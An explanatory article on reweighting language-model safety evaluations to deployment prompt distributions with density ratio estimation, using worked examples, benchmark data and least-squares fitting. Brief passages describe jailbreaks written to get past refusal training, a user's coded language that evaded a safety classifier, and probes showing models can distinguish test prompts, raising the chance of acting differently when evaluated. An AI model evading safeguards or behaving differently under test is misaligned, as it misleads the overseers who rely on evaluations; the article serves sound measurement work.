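# Reweighting safety evaluations to match deployment prompts with least-squares density ratio estimation

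## Evaluation prompts, deployment prompts and the weighted failure rate

Reweighting is a statistical method that uses the results of a developer's pre-release safety evaluation to predict how often a language model will fail in use. Evaluation prompts differ from the prompts that users send, so the share of unsafe responses in the evaluation can be far from the share that users will see. Reweighting corrects for this by weighting each evaluation prompt by its density ratio, which is its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the evaluation. This ratio is not known in advance, so an analyst has to estimate it from two samples of prompts, one from the evaluation and one from real use. Least-squares density ratio estimation is a family of methods that fit the ratio directly, much as ordinary regression fits a line, and the simplest of them has an explicit formula for its solution.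 The weighting idea comes from survey sampling and is more than half a century older than today's language models.

### What a safety evaluation measures

In a safety evaluation, a developer or an outside tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the model and passes each response to a grader, often a second language model following written instructions. The grader marks each response safe or unsafe, and the failure rate is the share marked unsafe. Developers such as OpenAI publish failure rates by category in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

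Evaluation prompts rarely resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's usual test sets as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real user prompts that evaluators picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial (written to get a forbidden response out of the model). Picking them this way makes sense because failures in ordinary conversation are rare, so a test on ordinary prompts would find few or none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model which fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and 520 is the size of AdvBench, one of the best-known public sets of harmful requests. Hard prompts produce enough failures to compare two models or to find out which kinds of request make a model fail.

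But the failure rate on hard prompts is not the rate that users would experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its main test of disallowed content around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) carries the same warning above a table in which the model gives unsafe responses to 29.7% of the prompts about gore, 19.4% of those about sexual content and 4.3% of those about nonviolent crime. The table shows that the model does significantly worse on gore than its predecessor, but not how many conversations in a million will contain an unsafe response.

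The choice of prompts can also bias comparisons between models. One test in the Astra card used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write jailbreaks that would work against earlier GPT models. Two earlier models scored worse than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts targeted such models.

Some researchers carry the raw rate over to deployment anyway. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects failures in deployment by multiplying each model's average failure rate on 90 prompts, measured from 9,000 responses per model, by the expected number of queries. The formula has no term for how often users send prompts like those 90. OpenAI made a rough correction in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. Its test for gender bias uses more than 600 prompts chosen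 to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10. That brings the rate down to a believable size, but it divides every model's rate by the same number, whether the model does badly on easy prompts or only on hard ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general problem an evaluation gap, and finds that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. One cause of this gap, and the one that reweighting addresses, is the difference between evaluation prompts and deployment prompts.

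### How far the prompts differ, and how fast they drift

Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. To measure similarity, Kaur turned each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways, once from its word frequencies and once with a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together. With word frequencies, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. With the neural network, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

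Part of that ratio only reflects how narrow the benchmarks are, since prompts on a single theme resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. When Kaur measured distances between whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. LMSYS-Chat-1M also samples only ordinary use, and an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

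Deployment prompts also vary by month, user and place. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this variation in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a public dataset of about a million queries from people who agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. They kept unique English prompts that opened a conversation, about 479,000 of them from April 2023 to May 2024, and split them in three ways. They divided the prompts into 12 equal buckets in date order, which they call months. They also formed eight user groups based on how early someone started and how many prompts a day they sent, using IP addresses to approximate individual users. Finally, they selected nine places, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. They paired earlier months with later ones, and each user group or place with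 the others, to get 192 settings in which a model might be trained on prompts from one population and then used by another.

In each setting they drew 1,000 evaluation prompts and 1,000 deployment prompts and compared the two samples with several measures. The most informative was MAUVE, which groups texts into clusters by meaning and compares how often each sample lands in each cluster. Its score ranges from 0 to 1, with scores near 1 meaning that the samples are alike. For calibration, they also scored 72 pairs of samples drawn at random from the whole dataset.

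| Prompts split by | Settings | MAUVE | Losses to oracle | Wins over oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| Random | 72 pairs | 0.96 | – | – |

The last two columns come from the second half of the study, which tested whether the shift does any harm. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models (two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. GPT-4o then judged whether each model or an "oracle" gave the better answer. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the population that supplied the test. Averaged over the three kinds of split, the model trained on mismatched prompts lost 73% of the comparisons.

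The 73% is a rate of head-to-head losses on answer quality, not a rate of unsafe responses. The study used a version of WildChat with toxic conversations filtered out. The losses on users and locations also look too lopsided for differences in topic to explain, and the paper's example prompts suggest another explanation. High-volume users repeat one template with small changes, and two of the Pennsylvania examples are requests for scripts about college sports. If a few people supply much of a bucket, the oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts, even though the researchers kept exact duplicates out.

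The MAUVE scores matter more for reweighting than the losses do, and the scores for time matter most. Half a year of ordinary drift on one service moves the prompts well outside the range of random variation, and the score falls further as the time gap grows. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format.

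### Covariate shift and the density ratio

The n graded prompts come from the evaluation distribution P, and the released model will receive prompts from the deployment distribution Q. A prompt x has probability p(x) under P and q(x) under Q. The model fails on x with probability f(x), since it picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next. An ordinary evaluation estimates the average of f over P, E_P[f(x)], but the developer wants the average over Q, E_Q[f(x)].

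Covariate shift occurs when P and Q differ but f stays the same. A covariate is an input variable. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*. They had built a lung cancer prediction model on data from a screening trial and wanted to estimate how well it would perform for everyone in the United States eligible for screening. They point out that a difference between the two populations distorts the estimate only if it involves something related to error. For example, if users write longer prompts than evaluators do, but length is unrelated to failure, the raw failure rate needs no correction for length.

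The density ratio, or weight, of a prompt is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A prompt with a weight of 4 is four times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, and a prompt with a weight of 0.01 is a hundred times rarer. With these weights, an average over evaluation prompts becomes an average over deployment prompts:

E_Q[f(x)] = Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · f(x)

= Σ p(x) w(x) f(x) = E_P[w(x) f(x)]

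The sums run over all possible prompts, and the only step is to multiply and divide by p(x). The right-hand side is an average over P, from which the evaluator has a sample.

Two estimates follow. Let yᵢ be 1 if the grader marked the response to prompt xᵢ unsafe and 0 if not. The plain estimate averages the weighted failures over the n prompts:

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights in place of n:

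Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

The weights average exactly 1 under P, because Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x) = 1, so the two denominators are close in a large sample. If the weights are exact, the plain estimate is right on average, while the self-normalised estimate has a small bias that shrinks as n grows. But the self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 100%, and it doesn't change if every weight is too large by the same factor, which is useful when the weights are themselves estimates.

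The method has roots in survey statistics and machine learning. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, trace it to Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who showed in 1952 how to estimate a population total from a survey that reaches some people more readily than others, by dividing each answer by the person's chance of being in the sample. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, trace the machine learning work to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who weighted a model's training data by the density ratio in 2000, and to Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues, who applied the same weights to model testing in 2007. Brenning and Suesse also map nitrogen dioxide in Germany, where monitoring stations are unevenly spread, and found that the standard test overstated the map's error across the whole country. A safety evaluation full of adversarial prompts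 similarly overstates the failure rate in deployment.

### The two conditions

The derivation needs overlap, meaning that p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. Every kind of prompt found in deployment must therefore have some chance of appearing in the evaluation. The reverse is not required. An evaluation prompt that no user would ever send gets a weight of zero, which wastes only the effort of grading it. But a kind of deployment prompt that never appears in the evaluation is missing from the sum, and no choice of weights can correct for that. In Kaur's extreme case, all of a model's failures lie in a region that the evaluation almost never samples and users visit almost all the time. The model can then pass every evaluation prompt and still have a deployment failure rate close to 100%.

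The derivation also uses a single f(x) for both distributions, so the chance of failure on a given prompt must be the same in deployment as in the evaluation. Morrison and colleagues call this exchangeability, and Chen and colleagues call it the absence of concept drift. For a language model, this covers everything besides the prompt that could affect the grade, including the model version, the developer's standing instructions, the available tools and the grader. OpenAI, for example, runs its tests of disallowed content without the additional safeguards that protect the model in production. Even with perfect weights, those scores would give a deployment failure rate for the model without those safeguards, rather than for the system people use.

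Before release, an analyst can use a sample of deployment prompts to check whether the evaluation is missing whole topics or languages. But the sample gives no evidence on whether f has changed, because nobody has graded any responses to those prompts.

### A worked example

In this example, an evaluation contains benign, borderline and adversarial prompts. Borderline prompts touch on a sensitive subject without plainly asking for anything forbidden. The numbers are hypothetical, but the proportions resemble those the system cards describe, with many hard prompts in the evaluation and very few in deployment.

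| Category | Share of evaluation (P) | Share of deployment (Q) | Weight | Failure rate | Adds to raw rate | Adds to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20% | 97% | 4.85 | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.097 points |
| Borderline | 30% | 2.5% | 0.083 | 2% | 0.60 points | 0.050 points |
| Adversarial | 50% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 10% | 5.00 points | 0.050 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 5.62% | 0.197% |

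Each weight is the share in deployment divided by the share in the evaluation, so benign prompts get 97/20 = 4.85. The raw failure rate is 5.62%, and the weighted rate is 0.197%, about 28 times lower. Over a million prompts, the weighted rate implies 1,970 expected failures rather than 56,200. Dividing the raw rate by 10, as OpenAI did for its bias test, would have given 0.562%, still nearly three times the weighted rate.

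Weighting also changes how much each group of prompts contributes to the total failure rate. Adversarial prompts account for 89% of the raw rate but only about a quarter of the weighted rate, while the share from benign prompts rises from almost nothing to half. Yet benign prompts are the smallest group in the evaluation and fail least often. In a set of 1,000 prompts, 200 would be benign, and at a failure rate of 0.1% the expected number of failures among them is 0.2. Half of the weighted rate therefore depends on failures that the test will usually not observe. The effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that a weighted sample is worth, helps quantify this problem.

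Weighting can also reverse the order of two models, which dividing both raw rates by the same number cannot do. Suppose a second model fails on 0.3% of benign prompts, 1% of borderline ones and 5% of adversarial ones. Its raw rate is 2.86%, about half that of the first model, so it would look much safer on a leaderboard. But its weighted rate is 0.341%, 1.7 times the first model's, because it fails three times as often on the benign prompts that nearly everybody sends, even though it fails half as often on the kinds of prompts evaluators like to write.

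In this example, the plain and self-normalised estimates are equal if the evaluator fixes the categories at 200, 300 and 500 prompts, because the weights then add up to 1,000. They differ when the evaluator draws the prompts at random from a larger pool. With 220 benign, 290 borderline and 490 adversarial prompts, the weights add up to 1,096, so for a model that failed on every prompt, the plain estimate would be 109.6% and the self-normalised estimate 100%. The choice matters less at realistic failure rates. Chen and colleagues mention self-normalisation as a simple way to reduce variance, but with failures as rare as these, the two estimates vary almost equally from sample to sample.

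Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of deployment prompts and adding up the results also gives 0.197%. With a handful of categories, this is the same arithmetic as weighting, done in a different order. With richer descriptions of a prompt, the two methods differ because weighting requires a model of the density ratio, while the second method requires a model that predicts failure from the prompt. Morrison and colleagues combine them in a doubly robust estimate, which is accurate in large samples if either model is correct.

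Using categories instead of individual prompts makes the second condition harder to satisfy. The calculation now assumes that adversarial prompts in the evaluation succeed as often as adversarial prompts from users. If the evaluators built their set from prompts that had already succeeded against earlier models, 10% may overstate how often real users' attacks succeed, and the weights can't correct for this because both kinds of prompt have the label "adversarial".

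### What the procedure needs

Reweighting an evaluation requires three inputs. The first is the set of evaluation prompts, with a graded result for each. The second is a sample of m deployment prompts, which the candidate model doesn't have to answer and nobody has to grade. The third is a set of features, the numbers that represent each prompt in the comparison between the two samples. In the worked example, the features were three category labels, and the weights came from simple division. With hundreds of features, such as the coordinates that a neural network assigns to a text, hardly any two prompts share the same values, so the weights have to come from a fitted function.

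Before release, the candidate model has no users, so there is no deployment sample from Q. The analyst has to use a stand-in, usually the recent traffic of an earlier model or, for people outside the company, a public collection such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues ran candidate models directly on stand-in prompts, without any weights. Their estimates differed from the later production rates by an average factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Even recent traffic records what people asked of a different model, and a more capable one may attract requests that nobody sent before.

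Errors in the shares of rare categories distort the weighted failure rate most. In the worked example, suppose adversarial prompts make up 1% of deployment instead of 0.5%, and the benign share is half a percentage point smaller. Few stand-in samples could rule this out, because public chat data mostly records ordinary use. The weighted failure rate would rise from 0.197% to about 0.25%, an increase of about a quarter, even though the model and its graded responses are the same.

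## Choosing the features on which prompts are compared

Two users rarely type exactly the same prompt. If an analyst treated each distinct text as its own category, almost every evaluation prompt would be absent from the deployment sample and get an estimated weight of zero. The analyst therefore compares the two samples on the prompts' features, φ(x). The weight becomes w(φ) = q(φ)/p(φ), so all prompts with the same features get the same weight.

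### What the features must capture

Let f_P(φ) be the average failure rate among evaluation prompts with features φ, and f_Q(φ) the average among deployment prompts with those features. The reweighted evaluation estimates

Σ q(φ) f_P(φ)

while the true deployment failure rate is Σ q(φ) f_Q(φ). The error is the difference between them:

Σ q(φ) · [f_P(φ) − f_Q(φ)]

The error introduced by the choice of features disappears if prompts with the same features fail equally often in the evaluation and in deployment. Under covariate shift, this error can only come from a property that the features leave out, that differs in frequency between the evaluation and deployment, and that affects failure. For example, if users write in Portuguese more often than evaluators do, and the model fails more often in Portuguese, features that omit the prompt's language will give an estimated failure rate that is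 too low.

Each new feature makes overlap harder to achieve, which is a reason not to add as many as possible. In the extreme case, the features are so detailed that they separate every deployment prompt from every evaluation prompt. Then p(φ) is zero wherever q(φ) is above zero, so all the evaluation prompts get a weight of zero. Evaluation prompts have many traits that would allow such a separation. For example, *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of overt trigger phrases that even unskilled bad actors rarely use.

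### Harm categories

The simplest features are topic or harm labels, like the three categories in the worked example. Survey statisticians call weighting by such labels post-stratification. Safety benchmarks suit this method because many are already sorted by hazard, in proportions their designers chose. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard category. A plain average over either set gives hazards that are rare in deployment the same weight as common ones.

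Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on binary proportions, such as the share of responses that passed. About 66% did not specify which risks they left uncovered. An analyst who reweights a benchmark without knowing what it leaves out can't tell where its prompts fail to overlap with deployment prompts.

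To show what a plain proportion hides, Yu and colleagues recalculated published results for 20 models from 2023 and 2024 with the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They took the refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of risky requests, and the prevalences from WildChat. The results for one model, Claude 3 Haiku, look like this:

| Category | Prevalence in WildChat | Refusal rate | Unrefused requests per million prompts |
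|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 80.6% | 11,500 |
| Violence/extremism | 0.79% | 84.8% | 1,200 |
| Hate/toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 11 |

Haiku refuses sexual and violent requests at similar rates, yet the expected numbers of unrefused requests differ almost tenfold. (The paper's main text swaps these two categories' refusal rates and results by mistake. Its appendix has them the right way round.)

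Yu and colleagues write that the recalculation preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but the ranking can change when categories are added together. On an unweighted average of the four refusal rates, Claude 3 Opus does slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 85.1% against 82.9%. But Opus does worse when the calibrated frequencies are added up, with about 20,000 unrefused requests per million against Llama's 13,700. Opus has the higher refusal rate in three of the four categories, but it refuses only 68.8% of sexual requests, against Llama's 80.2%, and sexual requests dominate the total.

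This reversal depends on the prevalence of sexual content. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports it at 5.93% in WildChat but only 0.08% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. If we use 0.08% and keep the other three prevalences the same, the totals are about 1,750 for Opus and 2,090 for Llama, so Opus is ahead again. Neither collection is a random sample of use. People share conversations they don't mind others reading, and WildChat's anonymous access may have attracted requests that people would not make from a named account.

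The prevalences also depend on the classifier that assigns the labels, here OpenAI's moderation tool. In tests for LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), the tool caught only 11.7% of toxic prompts from real users. It probably misses indirect language more often than explicit language, which would make some categories look rarer relative to others than they are. If it missed the same share of every category, the totals would be too low but their proportions would be right.

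People often refer to self-harm indirectly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 conversations on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the app's safety classifier did not flag later messages that contained only the code. Clinicians who read a random sample of 600 conversations found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1.0%. That is 20 times the WildChat share, though much of the difference must come from the kind of people who use a mental-health app.

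### From a category's prevalence to a benchmark's prompts

Even exact prevalences would leave a mismatch, because a prevalence counts every deployment prompt about a subject, while the failure rate comes from prompts written to provoke a failure. For *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), language models drafted five to ten prompts for each of 314 narrow risk categories, with instructions to make the risky intention clear, and people then edited them. The researchers added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appealed to an authority, expecting both to get past a model's safety training more often. There is no reason to expect a typical message about self-harm or violence to resemble these prompts.

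A category's refusal rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of prompts within that category. Zeng and colleagues found that models were generally less likely to refuse self-harm requests about cutting than those about suicide or eating disorders. Ambiguous answers also count as non-refusals in this rate, and a person who mentions self-harm while asking for help may need something other than a refusal.

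Stamatis and colleagues gave the same models several published tests, and the results show how much the choice of prompts can matter. GPT-5.1 gave potentially harmful answers to 44% of the suicide and self-harm prompts in one test. In another, which covered suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, it responded appropriately nearly every time. If such prompts are as common as in WildChat, at 0.05%, the first result implies 220 harmful answers per million prompts and the second almost none. The tests also use different grading rules, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. But an analyst whose only feature is the label "self-harm" has no basis for choosing between these estimates.

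The totals also leave out any failures in most of the traffic, because the four categories together cover at most 6.9% of WildChat. In the worked example, benign prompts accounted for half of the weighted failure rate.

Several labels per prompt would describe it better, but the number of label combinations grows quickly. Four properties with five levels each make 625 combinations, so an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would have fewer than two prompts per combination on average. For their pollution maps, Brenning and Suesse used a survey technique called raking, which adjusts the weights until each property separately has the same distribution as in the target population. With four properties of five levels, raking has to match 20 shares instead of 625. They found that it worked well when the validation data covered the kinds of cases found in deployment. However, raking can miss combinations.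 If long prompts in Portuguese fail unusually often, matching the share of long prompts and the share of Portuguese prompts doesn't guarantee the right share of long Portuguese prompts.

### Hand-written slices

Chen and colleagues designed their method, Mandoline, around features that an analyst writes by hand as yes/no questions. They call these features slices. A slice might record whether a text contains the word "not", or whether it mentions a particular group of people. To decide which slices to write, they divide the properties of an input into four kinds. The examples here apply their division to prompts:

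| Kind of property | Differs between P and Q | Affects failure | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and relevant (g) | Yes | Yes | The prompt asks for something forbidden, and a slice records this |
| Hidden and relevant (h) | Yes | Yes | The prompt has already worked against an earlier model, but no slice records this |
| Irrelevant (a) | Yes | No | The prompt ends with a stock phrase from the evaluators' template |
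| Unshifted (b) | No | Possibly | The prompt contains a spelling mistake, equally often on both sides |

Weighting on both g and h gives the right answer, but h is hidden, so the analyst has to weight on g alone and accept some bias. Leaving out a and b does not harm the estimate, and including a can ruin it.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with two numerical features. The first follows a bell curve whose centre differs between evaluation and deployment, but the two curves overlap substantially. The second lies between 0 and 1 in the evaluation and between −1 and 0 in deployment, but has no effect on the model's performance. Ordinary weighting uses both features. Because no evaluation point falls within the second feature's deployment range, every weight is zero, and the estimate is zero however well the model performs. Weighting on the first feature alone gives the correct answer.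 A stock phrase at the end of every evaluation prompt would cause the same failure if users never typed it.

In a milder simulated case, every deployment example had an irrelevant feature that only a small share of evaluation examples had. As that share approached zero, the error of ordinary weighting grew larger than the original gap between the two populations, so using no weights would have been more accurate. Mandoline did not use the irrelevant feature, and its relative error was 0.01.

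Their main theoretical result puts a limit on the error. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − ε,

error ≤ B + S + c · M · √(log(4/ε)/n)

B measures how much the hidden properties differ between P and Q among prompts with the same slices. S comes from slices that mislabel prompts, such as a keyword rule that misses a synonym, when the analyst has not corrected for the errors. In the last term, M is the largest fitted weight, n is the number of graded prompts and c is a constant that depends on the data. Grading more prompts shrinks the last term but does not reduce B. A new slice can reduce B by bringing a hidden property into g, but it may also increase M.

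In the worked example, the largest weight, M, was 4.85. Suppose a new slice picks out a type of benign prompt that makes up 20% of deployment and 0.2% of the evaluation. M would then rise about 21-fold, to 100, and keeping the formula's last term the same would take about 425 times as many graded prompts. The formula gives a worst-case limit, so the actual error may grow much less, but the slice has to remove a substantial bias to be worth adding.

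### How well slices worked

Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on image and text classifiers whose true accuracy on the target data they knew. They compared it with three methods that compute weights from the models' ordinary features. The first trains a classifier to tell the source and target samples apart and turns its probabilities into weights. The second, kernel mean matching (KMM), chooses weights that make the average features of the two samples agree. The third, uLSIF, is the least-squares method. The table gives each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points.

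| Task and shift | No weights | Classifier | KMM | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs: blurry images rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments: mentions of eight identity groups change in frequency | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another: one genre to many | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

On the photographs and the sentence pairs, uLSIF did no better than leaving the data unweighted. This is weak evidence against least squares, because the methods used different features. For the photographs, Mandoline used a single slice, the "blurry" label that the researchers had used to create the shift, while the other methods had to find blurriness among the many features of an image classifier. The comparison mainly shows that it helps to know what has shifted.

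Rough slices were good enough for the toxic comments. When the researchers replaced the official identity labels with keyword rules, such as checking for "male", "man" or "men", the error was 0.10 points, no worse than with the labels.

For the sentence pairs, nobody knew exactly what had shifted, so the slices recorded which answer the classifier gave and how uncertain it was. Slices like these can detect a change in difficulty that a list of topics would miss. But they require running the model on the deployment inputs, so reweighting loses some of its advantage when a language model's responses are slow or expensive to generate.

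The hardest test used HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words, which often leads classifiers to the wrong answer. The original evaluation data had very few such pairs in which one sentence did not follow from the other, so the researchers added 1% of HANS to it and tried to predict accuracy on the remaining 99%. The error was 16.9 points with a single slice for shared words. It fell to 11.8 after adding slices for likely contradictions, 6.9 after adding slices for sentence structure, and 5.9 after adding slices for the model's uncertainty.

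A neural classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart did much better, with an error of 1.2 points. Adding its output to Mandoline as another slice reduced the error to 0.6. The classifier perfectly separated the added HANS pairs from the rest of the evaluation data. This helped because those pairs came from the target data, so the weights could concentrate on them. Without that 1%, a classifier that separated the datasets perfectly would have left no evaluation examples to weight. A developer could do the same for a safety evaluation by adding some real deployment prompts to the test set and grading the responses to them.

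All of these tests estimated accuracy, where mistakes are common. An error of 0.16 percentage points is small for a classifier that is right about 96% of the time, but almost as large as the weighted failure rate of 0.197% in the worked example.

### Text embeddings

Hand-written slices cover only the properties the analyst thinks of. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. It can capture tone, style and subject without anyone writing rules for them. But it mixes relevant properties with irrelevant ones, and small differences add up over its many coordinates.

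Small differences on each coordinate add up quickly. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and the means for evaluation and deployment prompts differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each. With d coordinates and equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(0.15√d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median weight of an evaluation prompt is exp(−0.045d).

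| Coordinates | Best classifier's accuracy | Median weight of an evaluation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Overlap technically holds in every row of the table because a bell curve never reaches zero, but with 1,000 coordinates, no evaluation of realistic size would contain a prompt resembling those in deployment. Real embedding coordinates are correlated and many of them hardly shift, so the problem grows more slowly than in the table. Large weights also complicate the theory. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

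Some direct evidence indicates that detailed features separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to several datasets used to test models for deception. The probe labelled most of the datasets as test-like and separated them clearly from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It did worse on one dataset with short prompts about realistic situations. Activations differ from text embeddings, and deception tests are only one kind of safety evaluation. But a linear classifier is also a standard tool for computing weights, and one that separates the samples this well would give most evaluation prompts weights close to zero.

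The clues that reveal a test sometimes come from its environment rather than the request. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the two for coding agents. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took tasks from their colleagues' everyday use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and ran summarised versions inside evaluation software, so any remaining sign of a test was more likely to come from the environment. An analyst could use the same comparison to find features that destroy the overlap between evaluation and deployment prompts without describing what users want. Dropping those features is safe only if the model behaves the same way with and without the clues.

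### Choosing the number of dimensions

The usual remedy for too many coordinates is to compress them, most often with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, used it on recordings that a neural network had turned into 100 numbers each. When they tried to estimate the density of each sample separately and divide one by the other, the estimates failed, so they reduced the 100 numbers to eight principal components. Logistic regression, which estimates the ratio without estimating either density, worked on all 100.

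Other evidence suggests that the right number of dimensions depends on the fitting method. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compared several methods on simulated data with two dimensions and with many noisy ones, using a version of the density ratio that has an upper limit. In the noisy data, uLSIF was the most sensitive method, partly because noise pushed points out of the region that the samples shared. KLIEP, the method that Mandoline builds on, instead produced ratios that drifted towards 1 when the number of basis functions was fixed, which amounts to no correction. The paper's own neural method did best in high dimensions, but it also got worse as the number of dimensions increased.

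In *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) search for a few informative directions while fitting the ratio, and report better results than existing methods in several applications. This has an advantage over principal components, which keep the directions along which prompts vary most, whether or not P and Q differ along them. For instance, subject matter may account for most of the variation in an embedding, while the signs of a jailbreak account for so little that they are lost in the compression.

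Even a direction that differs strongly between P and Q may have nothing to do with failure. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues saw the converse problem, where the embedding did not capture the reason for the shift. They treated only a subset of their 1,620 labelled recordings as labelled, and chose the subset by several different rules. Logistic regression corrected most of the bias in small subsets when the rule spread the chosen recordings widely over the embedding space, but none of it when the rule picked the recordings the classifier was least certain about. Safety evaluators do something similar when they select difficult prompts, so weights from an embedding could leave much of the resulting bias uncorrected.

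An analyst can also use the graded responses to choose features, by checking which directions predict failure in the evaluation and keeping those. This works best for adversarial prompts, where failures are common. The benign prompts in the worked example produce too few failures to show which of their properties matter.

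## How least-squares fitting computes the weights

Once the analyst has chosen features, each sample of prompts is a list of numbers, and the analyst uses the two lists to compute a weight for every evaluation prompt. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, do this with unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), which fits the ratio of q to p directly, without estimating either density. If the analyst instead estimates p and q separately and divides, small errors in p cause large errors in the ratio wherever p is close to zero. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, note that this two-step approach performs poorly in practice.

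### From squared error to a closed form

uLSIF models the weight as a sum of b basis functions, each of which is a number computed from the prompt's features:

ŵ(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_b h_b(x) = αᵀh(x)

The analyst picks the basis functions in advance, and the fit determines the coefficients α. Ideally, the coefficients would minimise the squared error of the weights, averaged over evaluation prompts:

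½ E_P[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_P[ŵ(x)²] − E_P[w(x) ŵ(x)] + ½ E_P[w(x)²]

Nobody knows w(x), but it drops out. The last term doesn't depend on α, so it has no effect on which coefficients are best. In the middle term, w(x) turns an average over P into an average over Q, exactly as it does for the failure rate, so E_P[w(x) ŵ(x)] = E_Q[ŵ(x)]. This leaves

½ E_P[ŵ(x)²] − E_Q[ŵ(x)]

The analyst can estimate both terms from the two samples of prompts. Replacing the expectations with sample averages and adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, gives the function that uLSIF minimises:

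½ αᵀĤα − ĝᵀα + (λ/2)‖α‖²

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ, summed over the evaluation prompts xᵢ

ĝ = (1/m) Σ h(x′ⱼ), summed over the deployment prompts x′ⱼ

Ĥ is a b-by-b matrix that depends only on evaluation prompts, and ĝ is a list of b averages that depends only on deployment prompts. Neither uses the grades. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) points out that the use of two separate samples is the main difference from ordinary regression, where the linear and quadratic terms use the same sample of inputs.

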